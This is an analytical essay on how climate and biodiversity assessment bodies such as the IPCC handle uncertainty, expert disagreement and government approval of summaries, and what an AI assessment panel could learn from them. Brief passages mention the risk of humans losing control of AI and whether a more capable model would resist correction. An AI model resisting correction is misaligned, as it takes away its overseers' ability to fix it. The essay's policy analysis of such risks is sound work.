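They gathered earlier studies comparing IPCC projections with later observations, and interviewed scientists who had worked on ozone and on the ice of West Antarctica. Their best evidence came from sea level. The IPCC's 2001 report projected an average rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer ice had also shrunk faster than the models simulated. The projections left out greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost, which holds more than twice as much carbon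 as the atmosphere. Temperature projections since the mid-1990s had been about right. The main exception to the pattern of underestimation was the 1990 report, which had projected too much warming and sea-level rise.

The interviews suggested a motive for caution. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, thought scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's report. The climate modeller James Hansen had made a similar complaint. Hansen (2007) recalled that a glaciologist, John Mercer, had warned in 1978 that West Antarctica's ice sheet could disintegrate. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called the warning alarmist as more authoritative, and he believed that those who preached caution won research money more easily.

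The evidence is suggestive, but there is less of it than the number of studies implies, because several used overlapping data. Brysse and colleagues also acknowledged that the studies covered a small part of all climate projections. A decade or two of observations can depart from a long-term trend by chance. Oppenheimer, one of Brysse's three co-authors, had already criticised the IPCC's sea-level projections in public. Some of the examples also look weaker now. Carbon dioxide emissions were then following the IPCC's highest scenarios but later grew more slowly, and Arctic summer ice did not fall below its 2012 record low through 2025.

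### The sea-level range of 2007

The most disputed example is the IPCC's 2007 projection that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century. The IPCC could calculate reasonably well how much warming water would expand and how much mountain glaciers and the surface of ice sheets would melt. But ice sheets can also slide faster into the ocean, and the IPCC didn't trust the models on this point because parts of West Antarctica had recently changed much more quickly than the models simulated.

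According to Brysse and colleagues, they had at least four options:

1. Use the ice-sheet models anyway and explain their faults.
2. Present several rough estimates and discuss how far to trust each one.
3. Publish the total they could calculate as a probable lower bound.
4. Assume that the ice would keep flowing at about its recent rate, and leave out any acceleration.

They chose the fourth option and disclosed it. They warned in the summary that they could not exclude larger values, and that the top of the range would be 0.1 to 0.2 metres higher if the flow sped up in line with warming. But most people will read "0.18 to 0.59 metres" as the range of what might happen, although it covered only what the authors could calculate. The third option would have used the same numbers with a more accurate label. The IPCC's 2001 report had also given a maximum of 0.88 metres, so a casual reader could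 conclude that the danger had shrunk, even though most of the difference came from a change of method.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that consensus estimates become fixed in policymakers' minds, and that governments now had a greater need for "a full exploration of uncertainty", including extreme outcomes. Others objected in a letter to *Science*, excerpted in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), that the paper made "several misleading statements", including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. Several of the IPCC's 2007 authors later told interviewers that they had made the best judgement possible at the time. The rough estimates that critics wanted them to use were only just appearing, and some had not passed peer review.

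Later IPCC reports included faster ice flow, and the range for high emissions moved up.

| Year of report | Rise by about 2100 with the highest emissions | Treatment of faster ice flow |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.26–0.59 m | Left out of the range |
| 2013 | 0.52–0.98 m | Included, with a note that a partial collapse in Antarctica could add several tenths of a metre |
| 2019 | 0.61–1.10 m | Included |
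| 2021 | 0.63–1.01 m | Included, with a separate low-confidence warning that a rise approaching 2 m could not be ruled out |

The scenarios and starting dates differ slightly, and the 2007 range was meant to cover 90% of outcomes, while the later ones cover at least 66%. The increase does not prove that timidity kept the 2007 range low, because later assessments had better models. But it shows how much a reader could have underestimated the risk by relying on the headline. A sea wall designed for a rise of 0.59 metres would have been too low for even the middle of the 2013 range.

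A survey from 2013 is more direct evidence about the effect of working as a group. Benjamin Horton and colleagues asked 90 sea-level specialists for their own estimates. The typical answer for high emissions was a likely rise of 0.7 to 1.2 metres by 2100, somewhat above the range the IPCC published that year. In *Experts say the IPCC underestimated future sea level rise*, Abraham (2013) concluded that past projections had been too conservative. The survey fits Shanklin's suspicion, but the specialists who replied may have been more worried than those who didn't, and they did not have to defend their figures to reviewers.

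The 2021 report handled the problem better. It kept the range that could be supported with medium confidence and added a second, more speculative projection, based partly on a structured survey of ice-sheet experts. Planners who can tolerate some flooding can use the first, and the designers of a nuclear power station can use the second.

### The case against a cautious bias

In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2019) was not convinced that scientists avoid drama. He pointed to researchers who had confidently predicted the imminent loss of Arctic summer ice, and others who had predicted a spell of global cooling. Critics attacked both forecasts because the physics was weak. When one model produced very rapid ice loss from collapsing Antarctic cliffs, better statistical analysis later reduced the estimate. Schmidt saw no wish to minimise drama in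 either the criticism or the revision.

Schmidt's explanation for cases like the 2007 range was that scientists prefer what they can quantify. This fits the sea-level decision at least as well as fear of drama does, since the range left out the one process scientists couldn't calculate. Fear of drama would always push estimates down, but a preference for what they can quantify does so only when the missing process would make matters worse.

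A reader who signed as "stefan" commented on the post that bold forecasters were the exception. He argued that scientists who make bold forecasts risk ridicule from colleagues and public attacks, and that writing by consensus favours whatever most of the authors can accept.

More recent evidence supports both sides. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues checked the sea-level projection in the IPCC's 1996 report against nearly thirty years of measurements. The report had projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres, and the sea had risen by about 9. However, the report had underestimated the loss from ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so other errors must have partly cancelled that one out.

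The IPCC has probably understated some dangers, especially from ice, but this is too little evidence for a general rule of adjusting every assessment upwards. Applying such a rule to AI would be even riskier. Experts have underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that AI systems won gold medals at the 2025 mathematical olympiad well before many experts expected it. But underestimating AI's capabilities does not show that experts also underestimate its harms. Some AI researchers worry about looking alarmist, while others gain attention and funding by warning of disaster, so there are pressures both to understate and to overstate the risks.

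The preference for numbers is the more likely problem for an AI panel. Test scores are easy to plot, but nobody has a good measure of how much skill doctors lose when they rely on AI, or of whether a more capable model would resist correction. A panel can guard against this by listing the important processes that its estimates leave out and stating whether each would raise or lower the result.

### A fixed vocabulary for uncertainty

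Panels also need words for how sure they are. The IPCC mostly left this to each group of authors until its third assessment, for which the climate scientists Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote common guidance. The three working groups still used different systems in 2007. After a 2010 review by the InterAcademy Council recommended a common approach, the IPCC adopted calibrated language with two scales, which its authors used for the fifth and sixth assessments.

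The likelihood scale turns a probability into a word.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The categories overlap, so "likely" covers any chance of at least 66%, including 95%. Authors can add a few finer terms, such as "extremely likely" for at least 95%.

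The confidence scale expresses how well the authors think they know something. They first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings form a three-by-three grid. Confidence is lowest where evidence is limited and agreement is low, and highest where evidence is robust and agreement is high. In the other two corners, a few studies may all agree, or many good studies may conflict. The authors then choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. The grid is only a guide, so two teams with the same ratings could choose different levels.

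Readers easily confuse the likelihood and confidence scales. In 2007 the IPCC judged it "more likely than not" (a probability above 50%) that humans had contributed to an increase in intense tropical cyclones. In 2012 it had "low confidence" in such a link. The 2012 statement means that the evidence was too weak to support much of a judgement either way, not that the link is improbable.

The system has made the IPCC's authors more consistent and requires them to explain how they reached each rating. De Pryck and Hulme also describe its drawbacks. Detailed studies of how a particular community copes with drought seldom fit the grid, so they rarely become key findings. Authors are also supposed to choose key findings with fairly high confidence or likelihood, which makes them less likely to include unlikely disasters. The newer guidance is meant to correct this by having authors report extreme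 possibilities that matter for decisions.

An AI panel could adopt the confidence scale almost unchanged. It should use the likelihood scale more sparingly, because climate scientists often take probabilities from models tested against past weather, and nobody has a comparable model of whether people will lose control of AI. If the panel did publish a probability for that, it would be reporting its members' opinions and would need to say so.

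### How readers interpret the words

A fixed scale helps only if readers understand it, and the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that most do not. In an experiment published in 2009, 223 volunteers read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probabilities the authors had in mind. Their estimates were too close to 50%, falling well below 90% for "very likely" and well above 10% for "very unlikely". Letting people consult the official definitions helped little. The estimates also varied with the volunteers' political outlook and beliefs about climate change.

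The researchers repeated the test with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages, and published the results in 2014. One sentence stated that heatwaves and heavy rain would "very likely" become more frequent. Few readers gave a figure above 90%, and most answers were around 70%. Both experiments also tested printing the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". This moved readers' estimates closer to the intended meaning, and in the larger study it worked across languages.

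The volunteers were members of the public reading isolated sentences, and a climate negotiator would probably do better. But ministers and journalists are not specialists either, and printing the numbers adds only a few characters. An AI panel that writes "likely" without defining it gives readers less help than the volunteers had.

### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Panels may hesitate to print ranges for fear of looking less competent. In five experiments published in 2020, including one on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues showed a total of 5,780 people figures on topics such as unemployment. Some people saw a figure alone, and others saw it with a range or a verbal warning that it was uncertain. A numerical range made people see the figure as less certain but barely changed their trust in it or its source. A vague verbal warning lowered trust more,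 though still only slightly.

Other researchers found that giving a range can even increase trust. In 2019 Lauren Howe and colleagues showed predictions of sea-level rise to a representative sample of about 1,200 Americans. People who saw a best and a worst case alongside the main estimate trusted the scientists more than people who saw the estimate alone. The advantage disappeared when the text added that unpredictable storm surges made it impossible to quantify the full effects. An AI panel that is honest about such limits may lose the same advantage, because much of what worries people about AI is just as hard to quantify.

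Reporting that experts disagree is more likely to weaken belief in a finding than reporting a numerical range. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found in 2014 that even a modest amount of scientific dissent reduced Americans' support for environmental policy. A later review of dozens of experiments, by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice, found that numerical ranges usually did no harm, but news that scientists disagreed often reduced belief in the message.

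These experiments mostly measured reactions within minutes, but an assessment body has to remain credible for years, during which some of its forecasts will fail. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc studied the effect of wrong forecasts on a small scale in 2012, with volunteers who used weather forecasts to decide whether to salt icy roads. Volunteers given probabilities made better decisions than those given only a predicted temperature, and they lost less trust after a wrong forecast. A panel that hides a serious disagreement may gain some trust at publication but lose more later if a dissenting member reveals it in an interview.

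### Forty experts and one number

Suppose a panel of 40 experts privately estimates the chance of a serious AI accident within ten years. Twenty-one put it at 2%, eleven at 20% and eight at 60%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, and the mean was about three times as high.

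The invented panel's median is 2%, because more than half its members chose that figure. The mean is (21 × 2 + 11 × 20 + 8 × 60) ÷ 40, or about 19%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 9%. In the IPCC's vocabulary, the accident would be "very unlikely" by the median and "unlikely" by the mean. No member chose 9% or 19%, and a reader could not tell from any of these figures that the panel had split into three groups.

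The median is also fragile here. If one member moves from 2% to 20%, it jumps to 11%, and if a second follows, it reaches 20%. The mean rises by less than half a percentage point each time. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost if the chance of an accident exceeds 10%. Using the original estimates, a government that relied on the median would reject the safeguard, and one that relied on the mean would adopt it. A minister would surely want to know that 21 members' estimates fall below the threshold and 19 above it.

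| Way of reporting | What the panel would publish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus sentence | "The risk deserves serious attention" | Fits every estimate from 2% to 60% |
| Range | "Between 2% and 60%" | Readers may assume the middle, 31%, which nobody believes |
| Distribution | The number of members who gave each estimate | Gives no reasons and looks like a vote |
| Positions with reasons | Each estimate and the assumptions behind it | Takes more space and more work |
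| Minority statement | An agreed text, with a dissent from the eight most worried members | Leaves out the eleven in the middle |

The best choice is to report the distribution of members' estimates and the reasons for each position. Members who estimate 2% might expect developers to fix known faults before they give AI systems more freedom, while those who estimate 60% might expect competition to prevent it. In that case, the panel mainly disagrees about how developers behave. Governments could then collect evidence on this, such as whether developers delay a product that fails a safety test.

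A split of twenty-one members to nineteen does not show that the majority is right about the risk, and the totals depend on who received a seat. Members should give their estimates before any discussion, as they would when scoring topics, and say whether the subject is their speciality. The panel could publish the specialists' answers separately.

Judges have long published dissents, and the court's ruling still stands. De Pryck and Hulme use this comparison to argue that an assessment can be authoritative without unanimity. They note that IPCC procedures already allow minority views in summaries, though people rarely use this option. The comparison is limited because an assessment panel can only persuade people, while a court must be obeyed even by those it doesn't persuade.

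Minority statements can also be abused. A company employee could use one to cast doubt on a well-supported finding, and a newspaper might then give that one dissenter as much weight as the rest of the panel. The panel could require dissenters to cite evidence, send their statement to the people who review the main finding, and print the number of signatories and their interests beside it.

### How the two AI bodies report disagreement

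The AI Safety Report has been fairly open about disagreement. The January 2025 edition reported broad agreement that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of human control. It then described three opinions about loss of control over the next several years: that it was implausible, that it was likely, and that it was a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity. The 2026 edition contrasted economists who expect new jobs to offset job losses with others who expect widespread automation to cut employment and wages.

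Describing all three opinions is much better than combining them in a single smooth sentence, but "some experts" could mean three people or three hundred. The report has no fixed scale like the IPCC's, so readers must also guess what "likely" means. The chair has the final decision on the text and therefore also decides which disagreements to mention. Bengio, the chair, has strong public views on loss of control, and including all three opinions was a fair way to handle that. Adding the results of an expert survey would have been fairer.

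The UN panel set itself a higher standard and has not yet met it. It says its mandate is "to document scientific evidence, consensus and disagreements". The disclaimer in its preliminary report describes the content as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. This reasonably protects the members, but because the disclaimer applies to the whole document, a reader can't tell whether 39 or 25 members support a given finding, or which findings they argued about.

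Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel had smoothed over its differences, which any body of forty experts should expect to have. They are right about disagreement among the members, but their criticism is too sweeping about disagreement in the research, which the panel reported well in its treatment of the economy. The panel compared forecasts that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years with a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply, and traced the differences to assumptions about adoption and automation. It also cited a survey in which experts disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less about how fast AI would advance.

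The panel treated loss of control differently. It wrote that the risk "grows significantly" as AI systems gain more freedom to act, but gave no probability, level of confidence or opposing view. Its list of evidence gaps includes jobs and biological weapons, but not loss of control. Readers have no way to find out whether all forty members agree about this. Unanimity would be surprising, given how widely AI researchers differ.

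Before their next annual report, the members could choose the dozen findings that matter most to governments, record their own confidence in each on a private questionnaire, and publish the totals with the main reasons for any disagreement. Forty people could complete the questionnaire in an afternoon. The totals would not need to include names, and any member could still sign a dissent.

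## Approval by governments, line by line

Governments approve IPCC and IPBES summaries line by line and by consensus. The authors attend the approval sessions and can refuse a change that the underlying report does not support, but they can't make governments keep a sentence. Approval therefore protects readers better against false statements than against omissions.

### From draft to approved text

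The scientists who co-chair an IPCC working group assemble a team to draft its summary, usually with two authors from each chapter. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, calculated that 14 countries supplied 60% of these drafters in the fifth and sixth assessments. The United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied 34%.

Governments' written comments on the draft show the authors which phrases will draw objections. After the last round of comments, the authors have about two weeks to revise the text, and they finish at the venue just before the session. Delegates may receive the new version only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. The co-chairs time the release carefully, because delegates can use extra time to prepare objections but complain if the text arrives late. Late release is hardest on delegates who have no colleagues to share the reading.

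The session normally lasts about five days. Staff project the summary on a screen and highlight the passage under discussion, the authors explain it from the podium, and delegates ask for changes. If only a few delegates object, the chair can send them to a "huddle", an informal talk with the authors at the back of the hall or in a corridor. For wider disputes, the chair sets up a contact group, a formal side meeting led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes contact groups that lasted several days. Any wording they agree on goes back to the full session, which accepts it when nobody else asks to speak.

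If the side meetings fail, governments can record the disagreement in a footnote to the summary, but they dislike being named there and usually prefer a note in the minutes. They can also delete the passage. Deletion also needs consensus, but a government that wants the passage removed has the stronger position because the others need an approved summary before the meeting ends.

In practice, governments cannot change a statement without the authors' consent, because the IPCC would face severe criticism if they did. Authors can also threaten to resign, though not over every paragraph. In 2014, governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from the synthesis report. The philosopher John Broome, one of its authors, recalled that delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" after the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

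Careful preparation is a more practical defence. In 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage about the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given limit. According to *Changing climate change*, the authors had heard that some governments disliked the idea, and had made sure they had support for each sentence in the relevant chapter. The passage was among the last parts of the summary that governments approved.

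### A sentence about fossil fuels

In March 2023, governments met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the summary of the sixth assessment's synthesis report. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes one dispute, citing the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia objected, and governments left the line out.

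The first finding in the published summary is that human activities, "principally through emissions of greenhouse gases", have unequivocally caused global warming. It attributes the emissions to unsustainable energy use, land use, lifestyles and patterns of consumption and production. This is accurate, and there was a scientific case against Finland's wording, whatever Saudi Arabia's motive. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry made up about two thirds of greenhouse gas emissions in 2019, and farming and deforestation produced much of the rest, so "the root cause" was too strong, though "the main cause" would have been correct.

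The summary does mention fossil fuels further down, where it warns that emissions from existing fossil fuel infrastructure would exceed the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C unless additional measures reduce them. Anyone who read the whole document could see the connection, but governments kept it out of the sentence that journalists and ministers were most likely to quote.

Governments had argued about similar wording earlier in the sixth assessment. Hai (2025), in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, reports that China wanted to replace "the phase-out of fossil fuels" with language about phasing down unabated coal power (coal plants that do not capture their carbon dioxide). Saudi Arabia and India wanted to remove the phrase altogether. The mitigation summary that governments approved in 2022 uses "phase-out" only once, about facilities with high emissions. Hughes found seven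 occasions during that session when Saudi Arabia asked to insert "unabated" into a sentence about reducing emissions.

The omission mattered at the COP28 climate summit in December 2023. Its president, from the United Arab Emirates, said there was "no science" behind demands to phase out fossil fuels in order to limit warming to 1.5°C. A spokesperson explained that he was "quoting the science". The countries that kept the phrase out of the summary had thus given the president a reason to dismiss it. But the omission did not decide the outcome, since the summit still called for a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems.

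The Bulletin's reports are valuable because they link a change to the country that asked for it. Leaked drafts are weaker evidence. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find*, for example, drew on a leaked draft that cited studies of corporate lobbying. Comparing a leaked draft with the final text can show that a passage was removed, but not who removed it, because authors also cut their own drafts.

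### Country groups in the 2014 mitigation summary

Governments made the best-known deletions in Berlin in April 2014, when they approved the fifth assessment's summary on mitigation. They were also negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The Kyoto Protocol had set emission targets only for developed countries, and several of those countries now wanted large emerging economies to accept duties too.

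The authors had drawn figures that grouped countries by income instead of by the Kyoto Protocol's two categories. Emissions had grown quickly in the upper-middle-income group, which included countries such as China and Brazil. Emerging economies had reason to fear that the figures would be used to argue for new obligations.

The written comments had already shown how governments would divide. One comment siding with developed countries objected to the statement that rich countries bore much of the responsibility for climate change, on the grounds that developing countries had produced 48% of cumulative emissions since 1850. China complained that the draft stressed the decade from 2000 to 2010, when its emissions had soared, and neglected per-person and long-term emissions. Both complaints relied on real data. A figure showing recent national totals makes China look responsible, while one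 showing historical emissions per person points to the United States, and scientists have no neutral way to decide which figure readers should see first.

A contact group worked on the problem over three days and failed to solve it. Governments then deleted the figures and the related paragraphs. Hughes reports four deleted figures, while some of the IPCC's own scientists later counted three. The underlying report still contained the analysis by income group.

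Governments also cut the section on international cooperation, including material on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the chapter on which that section was based, protested in an open letter. He estimated that governments had removed almost three quarters of the text, in some cases because only one or two countries disliked a sentence, and he suggested calling the result a summary *by* policymakers. David Victor and two other authors discussed the deleted figures in *Science* and proposed drawing more attention to the report's chapters and technical summary, which governments do not approve line by line.

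Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who also worked on the report, replied in the same issue that isolating scientists from governments was the wrong remedy. They wanted authors to think harder about the political meaning of a chart and to keep producing summaries jointly with governments. They were right that an income grouping is a political choice as well as a technical one, but that is a reason to show several groupings side by side, by income, by region and per person, rather than none. The deletion left policymakers with less information about a question they were about to negotiate.

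Governments do not always delete sensitive material. In March 2014, they approved a box in the impacts summary about the climate convention's goal of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. Later that year, they deleted a shorter box on the same subject from the synthesis report. The same governments can evidently accept or reject similar material depending on who chairs the session, how tired people are and how close the next negotiation is.

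### What the word counts show

Cases like these are a biased sample, because authors are more likely to write about the sentences they lost than about those that governments improved. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the full drafts that governments received with the final versions of all eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments. Every summary became longer, by between 17% and 53%.

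For the 2014 impacts summary, they also had the version that the authors took into the session, so they could separate changes the authors made beforehand, after reading the written comments, from changes made in the room. Of 886 changes, 598 came before the session and 288 during it. The earlier changes were more often about clarity and scientific rigour. Those from the session more often made the text relevant to policy, added examples or adjusted emphasis. They made up a third of the changes but almost half of the added length.

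Mach and colleagues also measured passages that they knew to be politically sensitive.

| Passage | Words in the draft | Words in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent slowdown in warming (physical science, 2013) | 54 | 128 |
| Cumulative carbon dioxide emissions (physical science, 2013) | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic damage (impacts, 2014) | 113 | 259 |
| Dangerous interference with the climate (impacts, 2014) | 445 | 593 |
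| International cooperation (mitigation, 2014) | 677 | 233 |
| Dangerous interference with the climate (synthesis, 2014) | 156 | 0 |

Governments usually dealt with a sensitive finding by surrounding it with explanation and qualifications. Heavy cutting happened mainly in two tense sessions. The process removed 47 words for every 100 it added to the 2007 impacts summary, and 33 for every 100 it added to the 2014 mitigation summary. In the other six summaries, it removed between 7 and 17.

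These counts show how the text changed, but they are poor evidence of whether it was distorted. A longer summary may be more accurate or just vaguer, and a new comma counts the same as a lost figure. The researchers also judged the purpose of each change themselves. One of the four, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the group that produced the impacts report, so he knew why people had made the changes and had reason to judge them favorably. The large share of earlier changes does not mean that governments had little influence, because the authors made those changes in response to government comments.

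In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from all six IPCC assessments and from newspapers. Compared with the technical summaries, the summaries for policymakers leaned towards the more severe end of the evidence, mainly by emphasising larger effects, but they stayed within the ranges that the IPCC accepted.

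This is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments routinely make the science sound milder. But the method compares only claims that appear in both documents, so it cannot detect findings that governments deleted. The draft might also have been more severe than the version governments approved. A more direct test would give independent specialists the draft and final versions of a passage, unlabelled, and ask which better represented the underlying report. They would also have to judge whether the summary omitted anything important.

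### Which governments comment, and whose comments succeed

*Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* (Bayer and Crippa, 2025) studied who tries to change a summary. Governments sent 4,954 written comments on the 43-page draft of the IPCC's 2022 mitigation summary, about 115 per page. The comments came from the European Union and only 42 national governments, less than a quarter of the IPCC's members.

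Countries with more oil wealth per person commented more. In the simplest version of the analysis, a one-standard-deviation increase in oil wealth went with about a third more comments than average on each passage. Governments also concentrated on subjects that affected their own economies. Those with large industrial sectors were more likely to comment on carbon capture, and those with large farm sectors on emissions from land. The pattern persisted after the researchers controlled for each country's wealth, scientific strength and other factors.

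This shows where governments put their effort, but not whether they succeeded or were wrong. A country with a large cement industry has an interest in the sentence about cement, and may also know more about the subject than the authors do.

In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) also studied whether countries' comments changed the text, which two assistants judged by comparing versions. The researchers then used the references in the summary to identify which chapter teams were responsible for each passage, and what share of those teams' authors worked in the country that had sent the comment. Their main analysis covered about 3,640 comments. On average, authors took up 31% of comments, and 8% led to a deletion.

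Some countries write better comments than others, and some passages are easier to change. The researchers therefore adjusted for the average success of each country and of each passage. This let them test whether Britain, for example, did better than usual on passages with an unusually high share of British authors.

Governments were more likely to get a passage changed when academics from their own country had helped write it. When those academics made up 12% of a passage's authors, the chance of a change was about 9 percentage points higher than when there were none. When they made up about a third, it was about 20 points higher. The estimated chance of a deletion doubled from 4% to 8% over the same range, although this result was only weakly significant. The researchers found no clear effect for authors who worked for ministries, companies or other organisations outside research.

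If governments were giving their authors orders, the effect should be strongest among ministry employees. Crippa and Bayer suggest that academics have career reasons to please the government at home, which can appoint them to national commissions and decides which fields of research to fund. To test this idea, they invited 1,201 people who had written for the fifth and sixth assessments to take a survey, and 225 responded. Two thirds of them thought IPCC reports influenced national research strategies and funding. About half had faced a conflict between protecting the report's scientific integrity and promoting their own research, or had heard other authors describe one.

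In an experiment within the survey, each author read six invented draft statements, each with a comment from a government, and decided whether to change the text. The researchers randomly varied whether the comment appeared to come from the author's own country. If authors favoured their own governments, they should have accepted more of those comments. The 167 authors in the main analysis accepted slightly fewer, and the difference was not statistically significant. Among the 19 who worked outside research, acceptance was nearly 20 percentage points lower when the comment appeared to come from their own country, but the group is too small to support much of a conclusion.

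Crippa and Bayer offer two reasons why the experiment did not match the real comments. People writing a real summary can justify a change by pointing to the full report, and they decide in teams, so nobody can tell who favoured whom. Participants in the experiment decided alone and without a report, and may have wanted to look impartial. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers admit they thought of it after seeing the results. They also estimate they would have needed about 400 participants to detect a difference as small as the one they observed.

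Differences in the quality of comments could also explain the results from the real comments. Hughes describes well-resourced governments collecting advice from experts inside and outside government before they comment. A country with many authors on a subject probably has many other specialists in it, so its comments on that subject may be better. Adjusting for a country's average success does not remove this advantage, because the advantage varies by subject. The researchers also adjusted for the length, readability and vocabulary of comments, but these are weak measures of whether a comment is right.

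Some accepted comments clearly helped the reader. The United States asked why solar power had a smaller share of electricity production than wind when both had about the same capacity. The authors rewrote a caption to explain that a wind turbine produces about twice as much electricity as solar panels of equal capacity. This change counts as government influence in the data, even though it improved the summary. The evidence shows at most that countries with many authors have an advantage, which is unfair to countries with few, whether it comes from favouritism or expertise.

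### Two names for what nature provides

IPBES member governments approve its summaries in much the same way. Their longest argument over vocabulary was about what to call the things people get from nature. "Ecosystem services" had become the usual term after a large UN-backed assessment in 2005. Economists can put a price on many of these services, such as pollination and flood protection.

Bolivia's government, among others, objected to treating nature as a supplier of services. In 2013, IPBES members adopted a framework that put ecosystem services alongside other ways of thinking about nature, including living in harmony with Mother Earth. IPBES experts later developed the broader term "nature's contributions to people", which gives culture a larger role and includes harmful contributions such as disease. Sandra Díaz and colleagues made the case for it in *Science* in 2018. Specialists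 in ecosystem services replied that their field already dealt with culture, and that a new name would confuse policymakers who had only recently learned the old one.

When governments approved the global biodiversity assessment in Paris in 2019, they used both terms in its summary. It states that nature and its contributions to people, "which together embody biodiversity and ecosystem functions and services", are deteriorating worldwide. The sentence is clumsy, but the finding is as strong as it would have been with either term alone. The summary also reports that 14 of the 18 categories of contributions the experts assessed had declined since 1970.

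The argument was partly about substance, because a term that encourages pricing also suggests which experts to consult and which policies to consider. But no country faced a new obligation if it lost the argument, so including both terms was an easy compromise. In Berlin, by contrast, emerging economies thought they could lose a great deal from the choice of categories.

### Whether approval binds governments

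Defenders of approval argue that a government can't easily disown a text it has accepted line by line. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the report they had approved. Some evidence supports this argument. Hai notes that the Glasgow Climate Pact of 2021 paraphrases several statements from an IPCC summary, and De Pryck reports that campaigners have used the summaries as evidence in court.

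However, approving a summary does not always lead governments to treat it as their own. In 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia all approved the summary of the report on 1.5°C of warming. The United States had the minutes record that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings". Two months later, at the COP24 climate summit, all four governments refused to let the negotiations "welcome" the report or build on it.

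Approval also commits only the people who take part in it, and a delegation from one ministry can agree to a sentence that most of the country's politicians never read. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* reports that British members of parliament underestimated how soon global emissions had to peak, although this was a central message of a summary their government had approved.

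The benefit of approval is probably real but modest, though nobody can measure it precisely because there is no version of the IPCC that publishes the same science without approval. Approval doesn't make any government act on a finding, but it does make calling the finding baseless embarrassing for a government, and a diplomat from a small country can use that in a negotiation.

Line-by-line approval is slow, and long sessions favour countries that can send several people. The IPCC's Interlaken session finished two days late, and others have run through the night. Hughes examined attendance at the sessions that approved five of the IPCC's synthesis reports. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one, 104 sent a single delegate. A lone delegate can't follow the main session and a contact group at once, and the important bargaining often happens in the contact group.

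Participation is uneven even among the countries that speak. In the sessions for the sixth assessment's three main reports, the EU and its members made 24% of the interventions that the Bulletin recorded, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%. Delegation size doesn't fully explain the differences, since Japan sent far more people than India on average but spoke much less. Small countries can also get outside help. Three of St Kitts and Nevis's four delegates to the 2023 session came from Climate Analytics, a research organisation, which helped a very small state to be heard but also let an outside organisation take part in the session.

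*Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025), written for a planned panel on antimicrobial resistance, calls for support that builds the expertise of government and expert participants over time. Paying for a second delegate's travel would be a start, but delegates also need specialists at home who can read the draft.

### Approval and the two leading AI countries

If governments gave themselves the power to approve the UN AI Panel's summaries by consensus, any country could block a sentence. The United States and China would have the most reason to do so, because the companies that build the most capable systems are based there.

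The climate record suggests that the two countries would be less likely to cancel out each other's influence on the wording when the science is uncertain. Hai coded which countries supported or opposed each other on 574 statements in six IPCC approval sessions. The main division was between older industrial powers, such as the United States, and newer ones, such as India. Countries on opposite sides were less likely to disagree when a statement was uncertain. Hai suggests that large polluters share an interest in emphasising doubt and can set aside their quarrel over who should pay. He describes this evidence as only suggestive.

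If AI assessments followed the same pattern, Washington and Beijing would argue most about well-established facts that single out one of them, such as where a dangerous model came from. They might quietly agree to weaken uncertain findings about loss of control, because a strong warning could lead to limits on both countries' companies. Readers would then mistake the rivals' agreement for a sign of sound science. The countries most worried about these systems could object, but under a consensus rule they could not restore a deleted warning.

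An AI panel's authors would also find it harder to refuse changes than IPCC authors, who can answer a delegate by pointing to published studies. A government with access to AI companies' internal records could tell the panel's authors that a sentence was out of date, and they would have no way to check. A developer could also pass its objections to a friendly delegation, and the record would show only the country's name.

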